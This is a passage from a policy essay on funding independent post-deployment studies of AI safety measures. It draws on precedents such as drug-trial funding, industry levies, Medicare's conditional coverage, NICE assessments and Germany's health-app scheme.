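Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out how much profit-seeking companies would spend on making AI safer. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each company. Each company can add training of its own before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the companies money, and more training makes accidents rarer:

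c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here c is a company's cost per unit sold, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and b is the extra cost when training is imperfect. k is the company's own safety data, and n is the provider's. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how well the provider's general training carries over to the company's task.

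Tsoy finds that the competing companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help each take business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training helps all its customers but it gets only part of the gain through its fees.

The provider can invest far less than the level that is best for the industry. If it charges subscriptions and the companies still do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that it invests a fraction φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of that level, where φ is the share of the gain it wins in negotiations. If φ and ρ are both one half, the fraction is a quarter. The companies would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

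Minimum safety standards never reduce total safety investment in this model, although very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market or lead companies not to use AI. Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules could backfire in an earlier model, in which only one company buys access.

Tsoy's results come from theory rather than data. They depend on the companies being alike, on AI not driving any of them out of business, and on regulators enforcing rules perfectly. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main analysis doesn't count direct harm to consumers.

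The most important assumption for post-deployment evidence is that everyone already knows how much each extra unit of training reduces accidents. The purpose of a study would be to find that out. Without such a study, customers can't tell which measures work, so companies may compete to look safe.

Developers probably have less incentive to produce evidence than to produce safety, because they can charge more for a safer model but can't charge rivals for reading a published study. In Tsoy's model, a company also earns more when its competitors' costs are higher. A company that published a finding that helped competitors avoid accidents would lose some of that advantage, as well as the money it spent on the study.

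### When a few developers have most of the users

Real developers differ in size, unlike the five in the game. Suppose the study's $5 million gain is divided by share of users. A developer with 70% of users would gain $3.5 million, so it would benefit from paying the full $3 million cost itself, even though the others would get the results for free. The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in 1965. A developer with 50% of users would gain only $2.5 million and wouldn't pay alone.

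If two developers have 40% each, they can split the cost and each gain $500,000, and two companies can reach a deal more easily than five. Without a deal, even a cheaper study may not happen. If the study costs $1.5 million, either developer would gain $500,000 by paying for it alone, but $2 million if the other paid. If they decide separately, waiting is as good as paying when there is a 25% chance that the other will pay. If each pays with a probability of 25%, there is a 56% chance that neither does. In practice, each could wait a while to see what the other does, so the study might just be late.

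Free-riding is less of a problem in a market with a few large developers, but users still bear most of the harm when safety measures fail. The largest developers may also have the strongest reasons not to find out whether their measures work, since they have the most users who could sue and the most revenue to lose if a regulator restricts the product.

Large companies could add a safety outcome to some of their routine randomised tests fairly cheaply, so cost is a poor excuse for not gathering this evidence. TikTok ran its test, and the public learned about it from a confidential document. A company this large may well run the study, but outsiders will see the result only if the company likes it or someone forces it to publish.

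## Ways to pay for the evidence and keep it independent

A developer that pays for a study of its own parental alerts can usually also pick the researchers, approve the design and decide whether anyone else sees the result. The money could instead come from a levy on all developers, or from taxpayers, donors, insurers or large customers. Other industries have tried all of these, and their experience suggests that the source of the money matters less than who chooses the researchers and who can stop them from publishing.

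### When the developer pays

Drug companies pay for most trials of their own drugs. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated that the median trial supporting the approval of a drug in the United States in 2015 and 2016 cost $19 million. The company hires the researchers and usually owns the data.

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by who funded them. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Part of the gap may not be due to bias, since companies tend to run expensive trials on products they already expect to succeed. But the manufacturer-funded studies did about as well as the others on standard quality checks, so a regulator can't rely on those checks to catch the bias.

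Some of the bias probably comes from the choice of comparison. Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials in which a company tested its newer antipsychotic against a rival's. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them, even though the drugs can't all be better than one another.

Companies also leave bad results unpublished. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what appeared in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as failures or unclear results. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

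An AI developer could do much the same without falsifying any numbers, by testing a new alert against a badly worded old one or by not mentioning a study that found no benefit.

Hiring an outside firm doesn't solve this if the developer chooses the firm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate securities built from bundles of mortgages. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating. AI developers now choose and pay many of their own evaluators, and evaluators who want to be hired again have the same reason to be lenient as the rating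 agencies did.

A company can give up some of this control. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the contracts with board members, and nobody can end a contract without the consent of separate trustees. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, so Meta could let the money run out if it no longer wanted the criticism.

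A regulator can also make one company pay for one review. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person", and the firm pays whether it or the regulator appoints the reviewer. This would work well for an AI safety measure that had already caused concern, but it wouldn't fund a study of a measure that everyone assumes is working.

### Levies on a whole industry

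A compulsory levy prevents free riding, but some of the best-known levies pay for officials to check a company's work rather than for new research.

US drug companies pay user fees to the FDA. For fiscal 2027, RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists fees of $4,600,753 for each application that needs clinical data and $416,857 a year for each approved product. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency collected $1.46 billion that year, and fees covered 77% of what it spent on reviewing drugs. The FDA pools the fees, so a company isn't paying for its own review.

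The fees pay FDA staff to review the post-market studies that companies agree to run, and to look for side effects in safety data. The fees can't cover running the studies, so companies still pay for them and choose who does the work. An AI levy with the same rules would pay officials to review only the evidence that developers chose to submit.

The fees also give the industry some influence over its regulator. Congress has to renew them every five years, and the FDA agrees performance goals with industry representatives beforehand (Congressional Research Service, *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, 2008). The agency relies on the money so heavily that people often treat renewal as "must pass" legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Vogt and Randall's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002) reports that critics were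 arguing by 2002 that faster reviews had come at the expense of safety, though the FDA and the industry considered the programme a success. One safeguard worth copying is that the FDA can spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million.

Companies fund the oversight of their auditors through a levy they can't negotiate. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors' work. The board's levy, called a support fee, is $306.0 million for 2026. Public companies pay $280.3 million of it, and brokers and dealers pay the rest (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Companies pay in proportion to their market value, and those worth $75 million or less generally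 pay nothing. When the fee was new, just under two-thirds of companies owed $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 paid 87% of the total (Euromoney, *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*).

The board's weakness is that companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The board can only check the auditors' work afterwards, and firms can undermine those checks. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of upcoming inspections to revise old audit files before the inspectors saw them.

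The levy doesn't protect the board from the government, either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve both the budget and the fee, as its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows. The 2026 budget was 9.4% smaller than the year before. The board has since set a still smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. Some of these cuts may be sensible, but an AI fund that had annoyed a government could expect cuts too.

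The fee that funds the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute is a better model, because it pays for actual studies. Since the early 2010s, US health insurers and employers that run their own health plans have paid a small annual fee for each person they cover. The fee began at $1 and rose to $3.47 for plan years ending between October 2024 and September 2025. Most of the money goes to the institute, which chooses the researchers and must release their findings within 90 days of receiving them. Insurers and manufacturers have seats on its board alongside patients and doctors, but the head of a congressional watchdog appoints most of the members.

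In one of the institute's studies, researchers randomly assigned 15,076 people with heart disease to a low or a standard dose of aspirin, and found no significant difference in deaths, heart attacks and strokes. But about 42% of patients on the standard dose switched to the low one, so the trial could have missed a real difference. No company had much to gain from the trial, which is probably why nobody had run it before. Congress barred the institute from using a cost per year of healthy life as a threshold for recommending care, so the research insurers pay for leaves out one of the questions they most want answered.

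The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets about half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from carmakers. One committee chooses the studies and a separate committee reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. This arrangement helped when industry groups attacked a Harvard study linking fine particles to early deaths. They objected partly because outsiders couldn't see the underlying data. The institute arranged for a new team to reanalyse the data in confidence, and in 2000 the team reported almost the same result. Because carmakers had helped pay for the reanalysis, it was hard for them to dismiss the team as hostile.

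Half-public funding could do the same for a disputed chatbot study, but the research would be at risk if either sponsor withdrew. Researchers also need more cooperation from AI developers than from carmakers. Anyone can measure the air near a road, but testing parental alerts requires the developer to assign users at random and share its data. Any AI levy would therefore have to come with a requirement that developers cooperate with researchers.

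### Grants and donations

Governments can pay for studies that no company wants. In ALLHAT, a largely government-funded trial that cost well over $100 million, researchers followed more than 33,000 Americans with high blood pressure. In 2002 they reported that an old, cheap diuretic prevented heart attacks about as well as newer, more expensive drugs. The trial took eight years. Doctors changed their prescribing only modestly afterwards, while companies kept promoting the newer drugs.

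Public research can move faster than this. RECOVERY, the British trial of Covid-19 treatments, enrolled its first patient nine days after researchers drafted the protocol, and within 100 days it had shown that a cheap steroid saved lives. It relied on a research network that the health service had built years earlier. A government that wants quick answers about AI should set up its research teams and agreements with developers before it needs them.

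Grant committees usually let researchers publish whatever they find, but a grant doesn't give anyone access to ChatGPT's users. Bruce Reed, who leads AI work at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* that government testing would be great, but that the current US government is "not in the mood to do it".

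Common Sense Media funds its own testing with donations. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests of ChatGPT for Teens, has a budget of $20 million a year. Donors include the Walton Family Foundation, several financiers, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest (Common Sense Media, 2026). The Institute says on its website that some of its funders make products it tests and that it has complete editorial independence. Its board of advisers can't include current employees of funders, and Reed says the companies have no say in the tests or in what the Institute publishes.

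So far, this seems to be true. The Institute took the OpenAI Foundation's money in May and rated OpenAI's product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 in October. But one harsh rating can't show whether the Institute will stay independent or whether it avoids some topics. Common Sense Media lists the Institute's funders without amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would lose if the AI companies stopped giving. Publishing the amounts and asking companies to commit funding for several years at a time would make the promise easier to believe.

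The Institute models itself on car crash tests and has mostly rated products by testing them with invented users. It also plans to study children's well-being, but it can't run a random rollout without the developers' help, however much money its donors give.

### Insurers and large buyers

Car insurers have a financial interest in fewer accidents, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute chooses the cars it crashes, publishes the ratings and spent about $30 million expanding its test centre in the 2010s. Its sister organisation has the insurers' claims records, which are even more useful. In the 1990s it compared claims for cars built just before and just after antilock brakes became standard. The brakes had performed well on test tracks, but claims hadn't fallen.

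AI safety measures lack this kind of post-deployment study. The insurers could do it cheaply because drivers file claims when they crash, whereas no insurer receives a claim when a parent ignores a chatbot's alert.

Trout argues that governments should adopt a narrow insurance mandate, requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. The law would stop a developer from setting up its own insurer. Because the shared insurer would pay for any member's disaster, it would have a reason to fund safety research that each developer might leave to the others.

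Trout acknowledges that insurers don't always behave this way. Some have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to hide information or treat requirements as a formality. A single insurer wouldn't have to compete on price, but if developers owned it, they would again be overseeing research on themselves. Trout also sees much less promise in insurance for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own customers. Compulsory insurance would therefore fund research on catastrophes, where real outcomes are hardest to study, but probably very little research on parental alerts.

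Large buyers have a simpler option, which is to refuse to sign a contract. In 2000 a group of large US employers, which buy health cover for their staff, founded the Leapfrog Group to push hospitals to report on safety. The group gave hospitals a test for the software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Across 214 hospitals, the software missed about half of the routine errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Hospitals took part voluntarily, so those with the worst software may have stayed away.

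A government that spends $100 million on AI licences could set aside 1%, or $1 million, for a study, choose the researchers itself and put their right to publish in the contract. That would cover a third of the cost of a $3 million study, with two other buyers paying the rest. This could work for chatbots in schools or offices, but not for the free chatbots that teenagers use at home, because nobody buys those in bulk.

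### A pooled fund for AI

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund to pay independent verification organisations, outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Companies would pay into the fund but couldn't choose their evaluator. One public body would decide which organisations qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it.

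Organisations would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee would check that bidders had the right skills before comparing their prices and choosing one. Its members would serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts of interest. The developer could object to an evaluator if it had evidence of a conflict or a missing qualification. The fund would pay evaluators for following their plan, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more failures, since either bonus would bias them.

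The administrator would divide the money into five accounts: evaluations, a protected reserve, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for repeat studies and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. A similar fund in medicine could have paid to re-examine the antidepressant trials without the manufacturers' permission.

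The plan fits post-deployment studies in most ways, because an evaluator's study plan could describe a random rollout as easily as a set of test prompts. But the public would get only a short assurance statement and anonymous, combined results, while regulators and courts would get the full findings. Rival developers couldn't learn much from the public results about which kind of alert works. For studies of safety measures, the fund should publish the full method and result, leaving out only what would help attackers or identify users.

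Kalkar and colleagues don't set fee rates or a total budget, and most of the bodies they describe don't exist yet. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so the fund might create work for people like them. Someone else should therefore set the prices, but this possible conflict of interest is no reason to reject the idea.

### New York's fee

A New York law will make large AI developers pay for its administration, but it won't fund studies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Legislature, 2026) requires the state to charge these developers "pro rata shares" of the cost, and a developer that hasn't paid can't operate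 its most powerful models in the state.

Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the fee applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It will pay for a new office that will collect safety disclosures and reports of serious incidents, and publish a yearly summary starting in 2028. Like the drug fees, it pays for officials to read what companies send them. The money can't fund trials of safety measures unless legislators add them to the law.

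The fee clause also doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. The state could base them on revenue, users or the number of models, and the choice greatly affects how much individual companies pay.

### A worked levy

Suppose a fund pays for ten studies a year at $3 million each. It also keeps $8 million in reserve to repeat studies that look doubtful, and spends $5 million on shared methods, $2 million on publishing and $5 million on administration. The total is $50 million a year, about a sixth of the audit levy.

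All of these figures are invented, as are the five developers in the next table. Developer B sells mostly to businesses, C mostly gives its chatbot away, and D and E are small. The calculation assumes that each developer also assigns users to groups and supplies data at its own expense.

If C is the total cost, developer i pays:

Fᵢ = C × [w × Rᵢ ÷ R + (1 − w) × Uᵢ ÷ U]

Here Rᵢ is the developer's revenue from AI, Uᵢ is its number of users, and R and U are the totals for all developers. The weight w is 1 if the fund charges by revenue alone, 0 if it charges by users alone, and 0.5 if it gives them equal weight.

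| Developer | AI revenue | Users | Fee by revenue | Fee by users | Fee with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 1 billion | $24 million | $25 million | $24.5 million |
| B | $40 billion | 100 million | $16 million | $2.5 million | $9.25 million |
| C | $20 billion | 800 million | $8 million | $20 million | $14 million |
| D | $4 billion | 80 million | $1.6 million | $2 million | $1.8 million |
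| E | $1 billion | 20 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $0.45 million |

If the levy is based on revenue, each developer pays 4 cents per $100 of sales, or 12 cents if expensive studies triple the total. If it is based on the number of users, each developer pays 2.5 cents per user per year. The result in the scam filter example was worth $26 million before costs, and two results that useful would be worth roughly what the programme costs in a year.

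A would pay about the same under either method, but B would pay more than six times as much under one as under the other. Charging by users makes sense for studies of parental alerts, since the developer with the most users exposes the most people to a faulty alert. It works badly for studies of fraud or weapons, where the victims may never have used the product. It also misses people who use B's model through another company's app. Revenue is easier to audit, but a company that also sells phones or advertising would dispute how much of its income comes from AI. Weighting users and revenue equally is a reasonable compromise, and it gives a developer less to gain from manipulating either number.

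### Objections to a levy

Small developers may object that they can't afford it. In the example, E would pay at most half a million dollars out of $1 billion in revenue. If the fund charged by revenue, exempting E would add only about $190,000 to A's bill. But products from exempt companies should still be studied. When researchers in Singapore and at FAR.AI simulated crisis conversations, companion apps did much worse than general chatbots, and some of those apps come from small companies.

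Capture is harder to prevent. Many people who understand these systems well enough to judge a study have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or have taken money from one. A fund that excluded them all might not find enough reviewers. It could require reviewers to declare their interests, keep them away from decisions about companies they have ties to, and bar its staff from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave. Legislators could put the formula in the law for ten years, so that nobody has to ask developers to renew it and the bargaining that surrounds drug fees is avoided. A hostile government could still cut the budget, which is a good reason to keep some donor-funded testers as well.

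Committees can also be slow. In the scam filter example, a result had to stay valid for about ten months to cover the cost of getting it. If a committee takes nine months to choose a research team, the developer may have replaced the model before the study starts. The fund could approve teams and standard study designs in advance, and hold a competition only for unusual studies. It could also pick questions whose answers last. A finding about what parents do when they receive an alert should stay useful for years, whereas a measurement of how often a filter misses fraud may be out of date once the model is replaced.

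## How conditional payment has worked in health care

A fund can pay for a study of parental alerts, but it can't make the developer act on the result. Health payers have more leverage because they can stop paying. A payer that covers a treatment conditionally states what evidence it still needs, then reconsiders coverage once it has that evidence.

One of the earliest and best examples involves surgery for severe emphysema. In the mid-1990s, US surgeons began treating the disease by cutting away the most damaged parts of patients' lungs. Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, stopped paying for the operation because of the number of deaths. It then agreed to cover it only for patients in a randomised trial, which some surgeons thought unethical because half of the patients would go without surgery. The trial enrolled 1,218 people. Among those with the weakest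 lungs, 16% of patients who had the operation died within 30 days, compared with none of those who did not have it. The trial also identified patients who lived longer with surgery, mainly those with damage in the upper lungs who could barely exercise. Medicare has covered the operation for suitable patients since 2004.

Few conditions are this strict. Many payers let any eligible patient have the treatment and ask only that someone record the results. This is quicker and more popular, but it leaves no comparison group. Some payers also link the price to the results. The schemes differ most in what is supposed to happen when they end.

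| Scheme | Who can get the treatment meanwhile | What should happen at the end |
|---|---|---|
| UK multiple sclerosis scheme, from 2002 | Patients who meet clinical criteria | Prices fall if the drugs do worse than expected |
| US Medicare, from 2005 | Patients in an approved study or registry | Medicare reconsiders, usually with no fixed date |
| Dutch hospital drugs, 2006 to 2012 | Eligible hospital patients | The insurance board reassesses the drug after four years |
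| England's Cancer Drugs Fund, since 2016 | Eligible patients in England | NICE appraises the drug again |
| German health apps, since 2020 | Patients with a prescription or a confirmed diagnosis | The regulator removes the app unless its maker proves a benefit within 12 months, or 24 at most |
| NICE early value assessments, since 2022 | Patients whose local service buys the product | NICE reviews the evidence, usually after three years |

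### Medicare's unfinished studies

Medicare calls its conditional payment scheme "coverage with evidence development". Zeitler and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, found 27 such decisions between 2005 and 2022, which had lasted from 1 to 16 years. In four of them, Medicare decided it had enough evidence, dropped the data requirement and kept paying. In two others, it withdrew national coverage and left the decision to its regional contractors. The data requirements in the other 21 were still in force.

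Four of the 27 treatments had no approved study or registry. Medicare's decision on one of them, antibodies for Alzheimer's disease, was new, but its decisions on the other three were years old. Researchers had published at least some results for 20 of the other 23 treatments, so a lack of published results can't explain why so few conditions ended. Medicare often had evidence but no deadline for using it.

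Replacement heart valves that doctors insert through an artery had a few committed manufacturers, many approved studies, published results and clearly stated research questions, yet payment for them was still conditional. The artificial heart had six trials with published results. After 13 years, its manufacturer asked Medicare to reconsider, and Medicare revoked the national decision as "no longer necessary or appropriate".

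Covering a treatment only within a study can amount to refusing coverage if nobody runs the study, as happened with oxygen for cluster headaches, which are short attacks of extreme pain around one eye. A British trial published in 2009 had found that breathing pure oxygen relieved 78% of attacks within 15 minutes, compared with 20% for ordinary air. In 2011 Medicare agreed to cover oxygen at home, but only for patients in an approved study. No study ever took place, so patients couldn't use the coverage. Nobody could earn much from running a study, and many doctors already believed that oxygen worked, so they had little reason to ask patients to risk getting a placebo. Medicare also hadn't stated which questions it wanted the study to answer. After ten years, it concluded that nobody was going to propose one and gave up.

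Implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when it falls into a dangerous rhythm, had the sponsors that oxygen lacked. In 2005 Medicare extended coverage to people at risk who had never had such an episode, provided that hospitals entered each patient in a registry. The registry was built because the decision gave a handful of manufacturers a large new market and cardiologists badly wanted to prevent sudden deaths. In 2011 Sana Al-Khatib and colleagues used its records of 111,707 patients who had received a device to show that 22.5% were outside the groups in which trials had shown a benefit. Those patients were about three times as likely to die in hospital as the others.

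Still, the registry included only people who got a device, so it couldn't show how much longer they lived than similar people without one. Collecting the data also took a lot of work. Zeitler and colleagues explain that it never became part of hospitals' routine, which gave hospitals a strong reason to stop once Medicare dropped the requirement in 2018. An AI developer could avoid much of this work because its software can automatically record when an alert goes out. But its registry would also need to include teenagers whose parents didn't get alerts.

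### The 2024 guidance and drugs for Alzheimer's disease

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has tried to fix some of these problems. Its revised guidance, *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), asks sponsors for a schedule of milestones and an agreed threshold for success before a study starts. Sponsors should report results within 12 months of collecting the main data. If they use a surrogate outcome, they should normally cite published studies that followed patients over time and linked the surrogate to their health.

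The guidance also states that conditional coverage should be time-limited, but it sets no general deadline and doesn't bind the agency. CMS reported that it had approved more than 120 studies since the scheme began, and that 42 of them had produced evidence, on 14 of the 27 topics. It counted only three treatments that later received national coverage without the condition, one fewer than Zeitler and colleagues counted.

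Medicare's best-known condition on payment applies to antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2021 the FDA granted one of them, aducanumab, accelerated approval because it removed amyloid, although its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease. In response, Medicare decided in April 2022 to pay for antibodies with accelerated approval only in randomised trials. Once an antibody had full approval, Medicare would pay for it more widely, as long as doctors contributed data to a study or registry.

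The second tier came into use in July 2023, when a similar drug, lecanemab, received full approval. In a trial of about 1,800 people, lecanemab had slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, though it also caused swelling or bleeding in some patients' brains. Medicare began covering it for patients whose doctors submit test results to a registry, and in 2024 did the same for a third antibody, donanemab. The manufacturer of aducanumab discontinued that drug the same year.

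Matching the strictness of the condition to the strength of the evidence seems sensible. But this registry, like the one for defibrillators, follows only treated patients, so it can help doctors learn how often brain bleeding happens in ordinary practice, but not how well the drug works.

### Drug schemes in Britain and the Netherlands

In 2002 NICE decided that four drugs for multiple sclerosis cost too much for the benefit they offered. Patients protested, and the Department of Health made a deal with the manufacturers. The health service would pay for the drugs and follow more than 5,000 patients for ten years. If the drugs slowed disability less than expected, the companies would cut their prices until each extra year of healthy life cost no more than £36,000.

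The deal depended on knowing how quickly patients would have become disabled without the drugs. No untreated patients took part, so the researchers used old records from Ontario, Canada. The first results, published in 2009, suggested that treated patients had got worse faster than the untreated Canadians. The scheme's scientific advisers thought it was too early to judge, and prices did not change. The economist James Raftery called the scheme a "costly failure" in the *BMJ*.

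The researchers then switched to records from British Columbia, which they considered a better match. With these records, the six-year results suggested that the drugs slowed the progression of disability, though the size of the effect depended on the statistical model. The ten-year results, published in 2019, also showed a benefit, which shrank over time. The second comparison may well have been fairer, but it is hard for anyone else to be sure when researchers change the comparison after seeing a bad result. NICE recommended most of the drugs in 2018, at lower prices. By then, doctors had several stronger ones to choose from.

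England set up the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2010 to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or hadn't yet assessed. The fund attached no real condition to payment. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues calculated that it had spent £1.27 billion by March 2016. Only 18 of the 47 uses it covered in early 2015 were supported by a trial that showed longer survival, typically by about three months. The National Audit Office reported in 2015 that the health service didn't have the data to tell how the fund had affected patients.

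The government rebuilt the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2016. A drug now enters the fund only if NICE thinks it could plausibly be worth its cost. The company must also agree what evidence it will collect, and must return for a second appraisal. The budget is capped, and companies pay back any overspend.

The new rules worked well in the case of olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcomas, a rare group of cancers. In a trial of 133 people, patients who took it with chemotherapy lived nearly a year longer than those who had chemotherapy alone. The fund began paying for it in 2017, while a larger trial was still under way. In 2019 that trial, with 509 patients, showed no benefit, and the drug lost its European licence within months. Many sarcoma patients had taken an ineffective drug in the meantime, but doctors might still be prescribing it if the larger trial had not been done.

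The larger trial of olaratumab was already under way when the fund started paying for the drug, so this case may make the fund look better than it is. *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread failure to comply with data requests under conditional drug deals in England. It adds that the data that companies did collect often varied in quality and missed the main uncertainties.

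The Dutch scheme shows how hard it can be to stop paying. From 2006 the Netherlands funded some expensive hospital drugs for four years while researchers studied them. In 2012 a broadcaster obtained the insurance board's draft advice to stop paying for drugs for two rare inherited illnesses, Pompe disease and Fabry disease. For most Pompe patients, the board estimated the cost at up to €15 million for each extra year of healthy life. Patients appealed to the public, and the government negotiated lower prices and kept paying. The evidence saved some money, but it wasn't enough to get a drug withdrawn from identifiable people who were already using it.

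The Netherlands had more success when it made trials a condition of paying for treatments other than drugs. One of these treatments uses heat to disable nerves in people with chronic low back pain. In 2017 Johan Juch and colleagues reported three randomised trials of it with a total of 681 patients. Adding the treatment to an exercise programme made no important difference to patients' pain, and the Dutch health care institute concluded that basic insurance shouldn't cover it.

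### German health apps

Germany has the closest precedent for AI software. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe health apps from an approved list, for example to treat insomnia or help people lose weight, and public insurers have to pay for them. The medical device regulator checks each app's data protection and technical quality and decides whether its maker has proved a benefit. A low-risk app without proof can join the list provisionally. Its maker then has 12 months to show a benefit, which can be extended to at most 24.

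GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public insurers, reports what had happened to all 74 listed apps by the end of 2025.

| Outcome | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Listed permanently from the start | 14 |
| Listed provisionally, then made permanent | 34 |
| Listed provisionally, then removed | 16 |
| Still provisional | 10 |

About two-thirds of the 50 provisional apps that had received a decision became permanent, though one in five of those permanent approvals came with restrictions. By October 2026 the list had grown to 62 apps, 50 of them permanent, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026).

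Germany therefore reached 50 decisions in about five years, while Medicare ended six conditions in 17 years. Germany also obtained better evidence than most schemes do. Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) cites an analysis finding that makers had submitted randomised trials for every permanently listed app. The report comes from the app makers' own association, and people in such trials usually know whether they have the app, which can make them report more improvement. Even so, mostly small companies ran these trials, and far richer AI developers have not run comparable ones.

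The comparison with Medicare isn't entirely fair, since an app for insomnia is much easier to test than an artificial heart. Germany is also fairly selective about which apps it lists. The health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) says more than 200 makers had applied since 2020, while only 56 apps were on the list in December 2024.

The payment rules worked less well. A maker can set any price for the first year, and insurers can't recover what they paid if the app fails. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but the two sides usually agree on it only after testing ends and then backdate it. If the regulator removes the app, the price from the 13th month is normally zero.

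Suppose an app has 1,000 prescriptions a year at €544 each, the average launch price. Its maker earns €544,000 in the first year whether or not the app works, and collects another €544,000 in the second. If the app fails, the maker has to repay all of the second year's revenue. If the app passes and the two sides agree on €227, the average negotiated price, the maker still has to repay €317,000. A small company may have spent the money by then.

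According to GKV-Spitzenverband, nine app makers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025. Insurers had paid nearly €8 million for the first year of apps that the regulator later removed, and they might also fail to recover more than €25 million that the makers of such apps owe them. Together, these sums are roughly 8% of the €400 million insurers had spent on all health apps. Insurers also calculate that, for apps that worked, high launch prices have cost them €56 million more in the first year than negotiated prices would have.

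Payments can also continue after the deadline for evidence. In 2024, the regulator removed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraines, from its list after 24 months without convincing evidence. The maker sued, and a court ordered the regulator to relist the app while the case continued. Insurers kept paying €690 for each prescription. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, and a higher court's decision ended the listing only in January 2026. Insurers expect to lose most of a claim worth more than €10 million.

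Germany is now adding rules based on how people use the apps. Since July 2026, makers of permanent apps have had to record how long and how often patients use them, with the first reports due in April 2027. Legislators also plan to cut each app's payment, starting in January 2027, by the share of users who quit within 28 days, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026). The app makers' association objects that some patients stop because they already have what they needed. The objection is fair because use is only a surrogate for health. Rewarding use may also encourage companies to make apps that are hard to stop using, which would be especially bad in a chatbot.

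### AI software and NICE's early value assessments

NICE's early value assessments, which it now calls early-use assessments, let the health service in England use a promising product while its maker collects evidence. For AI software, NICE contacts the company within six months to confirm that it has arranged the studies, and then checks every year. Companies must report any significant change to the software that could affect the evidence. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the data come late or look unlikely to settle the question.

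By May 2025, Lovell and colleagues, who write assessments for NICE, had counted 21 assessments, 19 of which recommended at least one product on condition that more evidence was collected, usually within three years. They see no clear consequence for a company that collects poor data, apart from a greater risk of rejection later. Money is also a problem. No one has to buy a recommended product, so a company may have few users to study, and the government had held only one round of funding for the studies, which supported seven projects.

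Most of the promised evidence has yet to arrive. When Lovell and colleagues published in October 2025, no assessment had finished collecting evidence, and they expected the first reassessments in 2026. In November 2026, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, counted 236 digital products in 33 evaluations, 28 of them through the early route. In 15 evaluations, the essential evidence still missing included how well the products worked compared with usual care or over a long enough period. Harmala and colleagues, who all work at NICE, don't report how many companies have since filled these gaps.

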